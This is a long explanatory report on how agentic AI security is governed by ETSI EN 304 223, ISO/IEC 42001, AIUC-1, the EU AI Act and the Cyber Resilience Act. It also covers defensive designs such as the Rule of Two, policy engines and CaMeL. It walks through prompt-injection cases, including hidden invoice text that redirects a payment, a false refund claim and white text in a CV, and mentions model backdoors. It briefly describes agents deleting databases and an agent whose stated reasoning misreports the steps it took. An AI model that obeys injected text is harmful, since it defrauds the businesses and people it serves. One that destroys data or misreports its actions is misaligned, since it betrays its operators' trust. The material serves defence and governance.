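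The only requirement on **human responsibility** applies where "human oversight is a risk control". The company must then design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight reduce the risk. If the furniture maker counts the finance manager's approval among its protections, it has to check that the approval screen gives the manager enough information to spot a fraud. If it lets the agent pay without approval, the requirement does not apply, and the general capability for human oversight is only recommended.

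ETSI requires System Operators to **test** an application before deploying it, with support from Developers. It does not specify which attacks to try or what result is good enough, and it recommends but does not require independent testers. The recommendation closest to a test for prompt injection is that Developers should check that a model's outputs do not give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". This does not cover the fraudster who wrote the invoice, who was neither an operator nor an end-user.

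**Monitoring** is also split between a requirement and a recommendation. System Operators shall log what the application and its users do, but only "should analyse their logs". A company can therefore meet the requirement without reading its logs, and may learn of a missing payment only when the supplier complains.

ETSI also recognises that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after a company has applied its security controls. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess applications against the provisions.

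### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Like ISO's standards for quality and information security, it describes a management cycle. An organisation sets an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. It assesses the risks of its AI applications and their effects on people, decides how to treat those risks, and records why it has adopted or left out each measure the standard lists. Later it audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

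An auditor looks for evidence that all this happens. At the furniture maker, the auditor would ask for the list of AI applications, the risk assessment for the payment agent, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk, and would also talk to staff and examine a sample of records. If company policy required a risk assessment before any purchase and the finance department had bought the agent without one, the auditor would report a failure to conform, and the company would have to correct it. The auditor would not normally test whether the agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

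In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, explains that accredited bodies can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard covers the management system and not an agent's behaviour. A certificate also has a stated scope. A vendor with ten products may have a management system that covers only two, so a buyer has to read the scope before relying on the certificate.

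A certified company could lose the €18,400 without breaking any of its own rules. Suppose the furniture maker's certificate covers its accounts department, and its list of risks includes prompt injection. The finance director thinks an attack is unlikely because the agent reads mail only from known suppliers. She accepts the risk, records her reasons and schedules a review for the spring. In October a fraudster breaks into the timber supplier's mailbox, and the agent pays him.

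A good auditor might have challenged her reasoning, and the company would have to review it after the loss. But if the auditor found that she had the authority to accept the risk and had followed the process, there might have been nothing to report. The process worked as the company designed it, but her judgement was wrong.

An audit also goes out of date, because the vendor may replace the model behind the agent a week later. In January 2026, ETSI announced TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuous assessment, and argued that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for applications that change through updates and retraining (ETSI, 2026). Continuous checks would reveal that the furniture maker's agent had a new model, but someone would still have to decide whether to repeat the tests.

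### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud computing, has tried to supply the technical detail that a management system standard does not specify. Its AI Controls Matrix is a spreadsheet of *control objectives*, or statements of what a protective measure should achieve. It contains 247 of them in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The Model Security domain has 13, covering threats such as poisoning, prompt injection and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

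For each objective, the spreadsheet shows which stage of the application's life it applies to and which party owns it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists five possible owners: the model provider, the cloud provider, the application provider, the provider of the software that coordinates models and services, and the customer. The furniture maker would be a customer. It could pick out its own objectives and use the accompanying 320-question questionnaire to find out how the agent's vendor handles the rest.

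A vendor can earn Level 1 of the STAR for AI scheme by publishing its answers in CSA's public registry as a self-assessment. Level 1 and Level 2 look alike on a sales page, but only Level 2 requires a third party to audit the vendor.

CSA also compared the matrix with other frameworks and found that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 objectives, partly covers 97 and does not cover five. Bregkou therefore presents the matrix as a way to show companies how to put the ISO standard into practice.

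"No gap" on 59% of the objectives does not necessarily mean that a certified company has done more than half the work. Bregkou describes ISO's own objectives as "high-level", which implies that the ISO standard covers a subject but leaves the method open. If so, a match in CSA's table shows that both documents address the subject, but not that a certified company has taken the particular measure in the matrix.

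### Certificates that include attack tests

AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents, includes regular tests of how an agent behaves when someone attacks it, which neither ISO's certificate nor CSA's questionnaire shows. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance against harm that agents cause, launched the scheme in 2025. Rune Kvist, one of its founders, compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, the attestation that many software companies use to reassure business customers about their security (Fortune, 2025).

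Zeltser counts more than 50 measures in the scheme, which AIUC has mapped to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list. Vendors undergo an annual audit, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, the Cloud Security Alliance's entry for a vendor of customer-service agents, notes that the certificate covers a particular product. Intercom, which also sells such an agent and holds the certificate, says the quarterly tests cover more than a thousand risk scenarios.

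A thousand test scenarios can still miss a weakness. If one attack in a thousand succeeds against an agent, a thousand independent attempts have only about a 63% chance of exposing the problem, by the same calculation as for the hundred hostile invoices. The chance of catching a flaw in the refund function is probably lower, because some of the scenarios test for other problems, such as offensive answers and bad advice. A fraudster can aim every attempt at refunds and adapt each one to the agent's last reply.

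Zeltser's larger concern is that AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would bear the losses if a certified agent failed. That is a real incentive to test properly, but only when AIUC has insured the agent and the policy covers the harm. Otherwise, AIUC risks only its reputation by testing leniently.

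AIUC-1 does not define an agent, so a vendor decides which of its products to submit and with which tools. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the report lists the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. Buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Vendors can meet some of the requirements on safety and effects on society with documents alone.

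In CSA's comparison, AIUC-1 has no counterpart to 104 of the matrix's objectives. Of these, 97 concern matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC deliberately leaves to SOC 2 and the ISO standards for information security. AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of the 150 objectives that remain without those 97. One of the other seven missing objectives is a dedicated measure against prompt injection, which is surprising because the scheme counts injection among the risks it covers. Testing may explain the gap, since an attack test shows whether injections succeed without requiring the vendor to use a particular defence.

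The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) rates the alignment between the two documents as "High". CSA is connected with the AIUC-1 scheme, as it has announced that vendors in its registry can add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries.

### An agent that can issue refunds

Suppose the furniture maker also buys a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and refunds money to the card the customer paid with. A customer who is happy with his table and has returned nothing writes that the warehouse has inspected his return and approved a full refund of €900. The agent may treat his claim as the warehouse's decision and send the money.

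An assessor would ask for different evidence under each standard.

| Subject | Evidence under EN 304 223 | Evidence under ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to refund | A list of the agent's permissions, with the need for each and an assessment of its risk | The decision to let an agent issue refunds, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk |
| Deceptive messages | A threat model and the results of tests before deployment | Records showing that the company carried out the checks its own process calls for |
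| Approval by staff | If the company counts approval as a protection, proof that the technical measure works | The approver's responsibilities and training |
| The vendor | An assessment of its security, including risks specific to AI | The process by which the company chooses and reviews suppliers |
| Records | A log of the actions of the agent and its users | Signs that someone reviews the agent's performance and acts on the results |
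| A wrong refund | Incident and recovery plans that the company has tested | An analysis of the cause, the correction, and a check that the correction worked |

The ETSI standard is less helpful for the refund agent than for the payment agent, because the payment agent had a permission it did not need, while a refund agent has to be able to issue refunds. The useful protection is a limit on the value of refunds, and no provision in the ETSI standard mentions one. An ETSI assessor could only ask whether the company had considered a limit when it assessed the risk. The ISO auditor could ask who set the limit and when they last reviewed it, but would not say how high it should be.

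AIUC's *Response to Consultation* works through almost the same case, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. AIUC was responding to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally and had consulted on financial institutions' use of AI. In the example, the vendor would show how it restricts the agent to approved tools and limits the number or value of transactions, and would provide its records of the tool calls. Human approval is optional. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and decide matters outside its scope.

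This is much closer to what the furniture maker needs to know. A tester who thought to fake a message from the warehouse would find the weakness before a customer did. AIUC leaves it to the organisation that deploys the agent to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

AIUC also advises organisations to keep records of actions and not to rely on a model's displayed reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. For example, the refund agent might write that it had confirmed the return with the warehouse, but a log from the harness would show that it never called the warehouse system.

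The same response suggests measuring an agent's exposure by the value and speed of the transactions it can make and by the time staff need to detect and reverse a mistake. For refunds the sum is simple:

largest loss = daily refund limit × days until someone notices

With a limit of €500 a day and a weekly check of the records, deceptive customers could obtain at most €3,500 before anyone intervened. The company can lower the limit in the harness, but how many days pass before someone intervenes depends on whether anyone has the job of reading the log. ETSI requires the log and only recommends analysing it, while an ISO auditor would look for the person who analyses it.

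### Do accountable processes have to come first?

Defenders of management system standards can use this example to support their case. A technical measure depends on someone knowing that the agent exists and having the authority to restrict it. Someone must also notice when a vendor update restores a permission the company had removed. At PocketOS, a required review might have led someone to question the agent's blanket permission to delete data.

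Zeltser holds a moderate form of this view. He advises buyers to check whether a vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate also has one for ISO/IEC 42001, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it. He thinks a buyer who sees only one of them has an incomplete picture.

Accountable processes are not, however, a *precondition* of technical security. An administrator at the furniture maker could stop the fraud in an afternoon by removing the agent's record-editing tool, without a policy, a list of risks or an auditor. Processes matter more afterwards, because they make it more likely that the tool stays removed once the administrator has left and that the sales department's new agent is restricted in the same way. A small company with one agent and little money should restrict the agent first and then give someone the job of keeping it restricted. A bank with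 hundreds of agents has to find out which agents it has before it can restrict them.

The defenders' argument also explains why an accurate certificate can still mislead. A buyer who sees the word "AI" and an accredited body's name may assume that someone has tested the agent, even if the vendor never claimed this.

### Adopters and effects

Adoption means something different for each of these standards. When Estonia adopted EN 304 223, it added the text to a national catalogue, which did not change any company's software. A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 submits its processes to an audit. A count of certificates would therefore measure how many organisations have audited processes, but not how many of them run agents or whether the certificates cover those agents.

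AIUC-1 certificates relate more directly to the agents. Intercom describes itself as one of the first companies to earn one, and Ada's certificate appears in CSA's registry. Both companies sell customer-service agents to other businesses, whose security departments are likely to ask for proof. Zeltser also finds that demand from buyers is the clearest reason for a vendor to seek the certificate.

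Early adopters are poor evidence of the effect of certification, because a vendor that volunteers for quarterly attacks may already have had a better agent than its competitors. A fairer comparison would follow the same agents over time, using AIUC's data on the share of attacks that succeeded in a vendor's first test, before it had fixed anything, and in each quarterly retest. Someone would also have to run the same attacks on uncertified agents built on the same models, because changes to the models during the year may make an agent harder to deceive without its vendor doing anything.

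## EU law on attacks that alter an AI system's behaviour

ETSI's standard and ISO certification are voluntary, but EU law is binding. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets a cybersecurity requirement that deals specifically with attacks on models, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this requirement to December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) already applies in part. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report attacks that exploit flaws in their products.

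A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and policing. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and an AI system that is a safety component in one of these can be high-risk. The furniture maker's payment agent is in neither group, but the company's hiring tool falls under Annex III because it scores job applicants.

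### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. A hiring tool that was secure at launch could therefore breach the Act if careless retraining made it insecure. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state how accurate the system is. Article 13 requires them to also state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested, but neither article specifies a unit for measuring it.

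Paragraph 4 covers failures that occur without an attack. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other software. Developers of a system that keeps learning after release must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed into later decisions. The hiring tool could create such a feedback loop if it learned only from people it had recommended. An agent that deleted a database unprompted, as Replit's did, would fall under this paragraph if it were a high-risk system.

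Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following attacks and weaknesses.

| Named in paragraph 5 | Example in the hiring tool |
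|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants false records among past hires, and the retrained tool favours one agency's applicants |
| Model poisoning | The vendor builds on a downloaded model with a backdoor, which gives a top score to any CV that contains a certain phrase |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An applicant words a CV so that the model misjudges it |
| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider questions the tool until it reveals details of earlier applicants |
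| Model flaws | Another weakness in the model lets an attacker change the scores |

Paragraph 5 probably covers prompt injection, although neither its list nor the plain-language summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* mentions it. If the hiring tool uses a language model, an applicant could add a line of white text to her CV instructing the model to recommend her. She is allowed to submit a CV but not to set her own score, and she designed the text to make the model go wrong. The general duty to resist third parties also comes before the list and does not depend on it.

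The Act sets no maximum attack success rate, and the word "appropriate" is vague enough that a provider and an authority could easily disagree about how much resistance the Act requires.

### Providers, deployers and human oversight

Article 15 binds the *provider*, the company that develops a system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The hiring tool's provider is the vendor, which would also assess its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems for which the European Parliament and Council list codes for outside assessment bodies.

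The furniture maker is a *deployer*, a company that uses a system in its work. It could accidentally become a provider if it set up a general office assistant to rank job applicants, because that would turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The furniture maker would then take on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the assistant's original vendor would have to disclose known limitations and give the technical access needed for tests, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn the product into a high-risk system. Vendors of general-purpose agents therefore have a reason to include this restriction in their terms.

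Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They should also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. These measures help against an attack only if someone checks the output that the attack affected. A recruiter might notice that the top-ranked applicant has a thin CV, but would be less likely to notice the good applicant who lost a place on the shortlist as a result.

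Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This is stricter than ETSI's standard, which only recommends that operators analyse their logs.

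Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extends this lower limit to slightly larger firms. A small vendor with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €1.2 million, while a large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

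### The delay and the unfinished standard

The European Parliament and Council postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems in Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

A further concession applies to systems already on the market. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage security improvements, because a vendor might lose it by rebuilding its tool to keep applicants' text away from sensitive functions. Its effect will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

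The main reason for the delay was the lack of standards. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements and have published a draft as *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

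Under the draft, a provider considers the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities and threats, chooses measures, and then carries out testing and documentation. For most of the named attacks, the draft lists measures under the five verbs of paragraph 5. It uses "control" for measures that limit the consequences of an attack, which could include tight permissions. Tests must take account of what the attacker knows, and new tests are required after certain events in the system's life.

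Unlike the Act, the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. But its clause on threats to generative AI is at most about a page long, while data poisoning alone has five subsections. The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a provider could follow it fully and still have an agent's token stolen. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible while methods are changing, but it makes the promised "objective criteria" easier to avoid.

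The public enquiry on the draft opened on 15 May 2026 and ran until mid-July. CEN's project record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a formal vote among the later stages. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI Act standards could skip this vote if the enquiry went well, and that any comments would then be held over for the next version. The finished standard would still give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it.

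ETSI's EN 304 223 is finished, but it gives no presumption of conformity because it is not tied to any EU law. A vendor can cite compliance with it as evidence of careful work, but an authority can still find that work insufficient.

A high-risk system that falls under the CRA also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if its manufacturer meets the CRA's security requirements and covers Article 15 in its declaration of conformity. Most of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

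### Was the delay justified?

The case for delay is that companies would otherwise have had to comply with a rule before anyone had explained how. The draft standard went out for comment eleven weeks before the original deadline. National authorities were also late, and the European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the date would have raised costs without good reason. Large vendors can pay lawyers to interpret "appropriate", but small ones might have bought the wrong tests or withdrawn useful products.

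The case against the delay is that Article 15 never depended on a standard. Harmonised standards make compliance easier to prove, but a provider may prove it in other ways, and ETSI's text had been available since December 2025. The delay also moves risk from vendors to people such as job applicants, who did not choose the tool and cannot inspect it. Because of the exemption for existing systems, some tools sold during the extra sixteen months may never have to comply.

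The argument for delay is strongest for the parts of Article 15 that need measurement, such as how many attacks a model should withstand. It is much weaker for logs, permission limits and a working stop function, which vendors already know how to build and authorities know how to check. Legislators could have kept the original date for those and postponed the rest, but they postponed everything. They did fix the new dates, so another late standard will not automatically postpone the law again.

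### What the AI Act requires of an ordinary agent

The AI Act sets no specific cybersecurity duty for ordinary company agents outside the high-risk categories. The furniture maker's payment agent could therefore lose €18,400 to a hidden line of text without anyone breaching Article 15, now or in 2028. CEN and CENELEC note that companies can apply their draft to such systems too, but that would be voluntary.

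The Act does affect the agent indirectly. Article 55, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses alongside Article 15, applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, these providers have had to test their models against attack and protect both the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. This may make the model inside the payment agent harder to deceive or steal, but it does not affect whether the agent may edit supplier records.

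The closest thing to a security duty for the furniture maker itself is Article 4, on AI literacy. It used to require companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. Since the Omnibus, companies have had to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A sensible measure would be a short session teaching the finance department how an invoice can contain instructions for the agent. Other EU laws may require more, for example data protection law if the agent handles personal data.

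US state laws on frontier developers don't cover the furniture maker either. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require an independent audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Even a strict audit requirement with thresholds like these would not cover most companies that build agents on someone else's model, or any that only use such agents. It would also address a different kind of harm, since SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

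### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA is more relevant to ordinary agents because it does not depend on a high-risk list. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours of learning of it. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident. A single platform passes each report to the national response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

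TechTarget explains that an actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw that attackers have used in the real world, so a flaw that the manufacturer patched first does not count. EchoLeak would probably not have qualified, since Microsoft fixed it before any known attack on customers. Severe incidents include those in which malicious code is introduced into a product. A vendor that found the compromised version of LiteLLM in its own agent would therefore probably have had to report it if the duty had applied at the time.

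The reporting duty covers products already on the market (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026) and continues after support for a product ends (Addleshaw Goddard, *CRA reporting obligations*). The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware, which the Commission interprets as the point when an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. The reporting platform opened without a field for when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026), so manufacturers need to record this themselves.

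The CRA does not cover many agents. Under the Commission's final guidance, which Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises, software that runs remotely and that the customer only accesses is not a covered product. The CRA therefore covers an agent that the furniture maker installs on its own computers, but generally not one that it only opens in a browser, even if both do the same work.

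Suppose an attacker targets customers of an installed coding agent through a flaw like Cursor's, in which a permitted command ran the attacker's code. If the vendor confirms the attack at 9 a.m. on Monday, it must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it does not report the attack, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026).

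**An agent that misuses permissions it legitimately holds.** Suppose the payment agent is installed software, and the furniture maker itself gave it the right to edit supplier records. The furniture maker has no duty to report under the CRA, because it did not make the product. Whether the vendor must report depends on what counts as a vulnerability. The CRA's definition includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model that follows instructions written in white text in an invoice has such a susceptibility. On this reading, the vendor would have to report each newly discovered way of injecting instructions once a criminal had used it. If no fix existed, the 14-day period for the final report would never begin.

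On the narrower reading, the product worked as designed and the customer gave it too much access. Constantin likewise describes the CRA as governing products, not how a company deploys an agent. This reading seems more likely to prevail where the customer chose the permission, so the vendor would probably not have to report the fraud. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the vendor had shipped the agent with editing rights that customers could not remove, because the weakness would then be in the product.

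The reporting duty is even less likely to apply when an agent deletes a database with no attacker involved. Nobody has exploited a vulnerability, and it is doubtful that the loss counts as a severe incident affecting the security of the *product* when the owner gave the agent deletion rights. Companies may still report such cases voluntarily. According to Hogan Lovells, the CRA lets manufacturers and others submit vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and near misses, and ENISA plans to add this function to the platform. Until companies use it, ENISA will probably receive many more reports of flaws in code than of agents with too much access.

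## Design rules that limit what a deceived agent can do

EU law does not settle what the furniture maker's payment agent may do, so the company has to decide. Engineers at several companies have written design rules for such decisions. The engineers assume that someone will eventually deceive the model, so their rules limit the data, tools and permissions available to the agent when that happens.

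### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns users against combining three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which is any text or image that an attacker could put in front of the model
- a way of communicating with the outside world that could carry the data away

An attacker can use an agent to steal its user's data if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send information out. EchoLeak depended on all three: a stranger's email, the company's files, and an image whose web address led to an outside server. Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft.

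The trifecta helps people who connect tools to an assistant one at a time. A mail reader, a file search and a web browser may each look harmless, and the danger appears only when one agent has all three.

However, the trifecta describes data theft, and the fraudster who wrote the invoice wanted money. The payment agent sent him no confidential information. An owner who checked that agent against Willison's list could reasonably decide that it had no channel for leaking data and leave it unchanged.

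### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover harmful actions as well as leaks. The rule is that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, "agents must satisfy no more than two of the ...".

| Property | Meta's wording | In the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" | It opens invoices from outside |
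| B | "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" | It reaches supplier records and the payment system |
| C | "An agent can change state or communicate externally" | It edits records and sends money |

A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context window, which holds the text the model works from. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check.

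The payment agent has all three, so under the rule it may not run unattended. Dropping A by accepting invoices only from known senders would not have helped, because the fraudster was using the timber supplier's mailbox. The agent cannot do its job without B, so the remaining option is to drop C by having the agent prepare the payments and the finance manager release them.

Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. In its example, an agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems but can no longer send anything out, even if an injection from the first stage may still be in its context window. By Meta's definition of C, the agent should also lose the right to change records at that point. Otherwise, text from a web page could lead it to damage the internal systems.

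### An email assistant in each permitted configuration

Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox, summarises new messages and sends replies. If the assistant has all three properties, a spam email could make it collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Limiting it to any two of them prevents that attack, but other harms remain possible.

| Configuration | What changes | A harm that remains |
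|---|---|---|
| B and C | The assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends | A criminal takes over a friend's account and sends the injection from there |
| A and C | The assistant has no sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment | An injection makes it send spam to strangers |
| A and B | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | An injection makes it mislead its own user |

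The last of these harms could cost the furniture maker as much as the original fraud. If the finance manager asks the assistant for the timber supplier's bank details, a hostile email could make it answer with the fraudster's account number. The manager would then enter that number into the bank's website by hand, so the assistant would not have to change any record or send any message. Zenity's 2024 exercise against Copilot worked the same way.

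Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers, which it considers one of the less serious results of prompt injection. The rule also does not cover the agent's own mistakes. An assistant that reads only trusted mail could still misunderstand a request and delete the inbox, much as Replit's assistant deleted a database. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

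### Google's policy engine

An engineer applies the Rule of Two when designing an agent. Google adds checks while the agent is running. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, describe this approach as part of the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), its collection of security practices for AI. It rests on three principles:

- Every agent has identifiable human controllers. The system can distinguish their instructions from everything else the agent reads, and it asks them to confirm critical or irreversible actions.
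- An agent's powers match its purpose and the task in hand. An agent helping with creative writing, for example, would temporarily lose the right to delete files. The identity tenets that NIST published in 2026 also tie permissions to the task.
- People can observe what the agent does and, where feasible, how it plans. This requires secure logs of inputs, tool calls and outputs.

The main enforcement tool is a *policy engine*, a program outside the model that intercepts each action before it happens. It applies fixed rules to allow the action, block it or ask the user. In one example, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Rules can also depend on earlier steps. If the agent has just processed material from a suspicious source, the engine may stop it from sending email outside the company unless the user approves.

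At the furniture maker, the rule in the Agent Control Standard example would defend against the invoice fraud better than a spending limit. It blocks changes to bank details once the agent has opened outside mail, and a policy engine could enforce it too. A spending limit would be a poor defence because €18,400 was the correct amount and only the account was wrong. A limit of €500 would block nearly every payment for timber, whether legitimate or fraudulent.

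Díaz and colleagues concede that it is difficult to write rules for a large range of actions, and that fixed rules don't account for context. For example, an agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be delivering the summary its user wanted or leaking the document to an attacker.

Google therefore adds a second layer that relies on AI models. Developers train the main model on examples of attacks, and smaller models look for signs of injection or predict whether a plan will end badly. This layer can handle situations that the rules do not cover. But it can also fail unpredictably, so Díaz and colleagues consider it inadequate on its own for critical or irreversible actions.

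An abstract with the same title (Díaz and Olive, 2025) calls the framework "aspirational", and neither text measures how well it works. Google has since released a sample agent for customer support and returns. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* reports that safeguards outside the model verify its actions and restrict the code it writes. For the furniture maker's refund agent, such a safeguard could look up the return in the warehouse system instead of relying on the customer's claim.

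### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the mail

A policy engine checks an agent whose plan may already have changed because of something it read. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, aims to prevent outside text from changing the plan at all. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an earlier version of the idea. CaMeL's name recalls the capabilities that Hardy proposed for his compiler.

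TechSpot describes the main parts. In the Friday payment run they would work as follows:

1. **Plan.** A "privileged" model receives the finance manager's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the invoices.
2. **Read.** When the program opens an invoice, a second, "quarantined" model reads the text and fills in a few fields, such as the order number and the amount. This model has no tools and no memory.
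3. **Track.** The interpreter, which is the ordinary software that runs the program, records where each value came from. It marks the fields from the invoice as untrusted.
4. **Check.** Before a tool call, the interpreter applies the company's policy to the values in the call and their origins. It can run the call, block it or ask the manager.

The program might look like this:

```
for invoice in invoices_this_week():
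    fields = read(invoice, ["order_number", "amount"])
    order = find_order(fields.order_number)
    if order.amount == fields.amount:
        pay(order.supplier, order.amount)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the white line. The line may deceive that model, but the program has no step that edits a supplier's record, and text in an invoice cannot add one. The fraudster can still falsify the fields. If he changes the amount, it no longer matches the order, and the program skips the payment. If he gives the number and amount of another open order, the program pays that order early, but the money goes to a registered supplier.

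Separating the two models would not by itself protect every task. Suppose the manager asks the agent to send a price list to the address in a customer's email. The plan has to use an address from untrusted text, and a deceived quarantined model could supply the attacker's address instead. Steps 3 and 4 deal with this case, because the interpreter tracks where the address came from and can prompt the manager for approval before sending anything.

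Schneier (2025), in the short post *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought CaMeL looked like an important advance. The design treats the language models themselves as untrusted components, as a security engineer would treat any program that strangers can influence. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

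CaMeL is limited because its privileged model has to plan the work before any model has read the material. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out whatever an email requests. The privileged model is not allowed to read the email, so it cannot write the program. The quarantined model may also lack the context needed to extract the right details. CaMeL could therefore handle the payment run, whose steps are the same every week, but not a request to "deal with whatever the timber supplier wants". It also does not identify phishing emails for the user, who may still believe them.

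Other secure designs also make agents less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by eleven researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. Their patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", and the researchers consider the added security worth the lost usefulness.

### AgentDojo and the NIST hijacking test

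If training or filters could make the model itself resist deception, an owner would not need to give up any usefulness. AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich, is a common way to test whether they can. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking) and gives the agent tools for each. The agent receives a legitimate task from its user and encounters a malicious one in the data it reads.

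*AgentDojo*, Inspect Evals' guide to one version of the benchmark, explains that the benchmark measures both an agent's usefulness and its resistance to attack. Both scores are necessary because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

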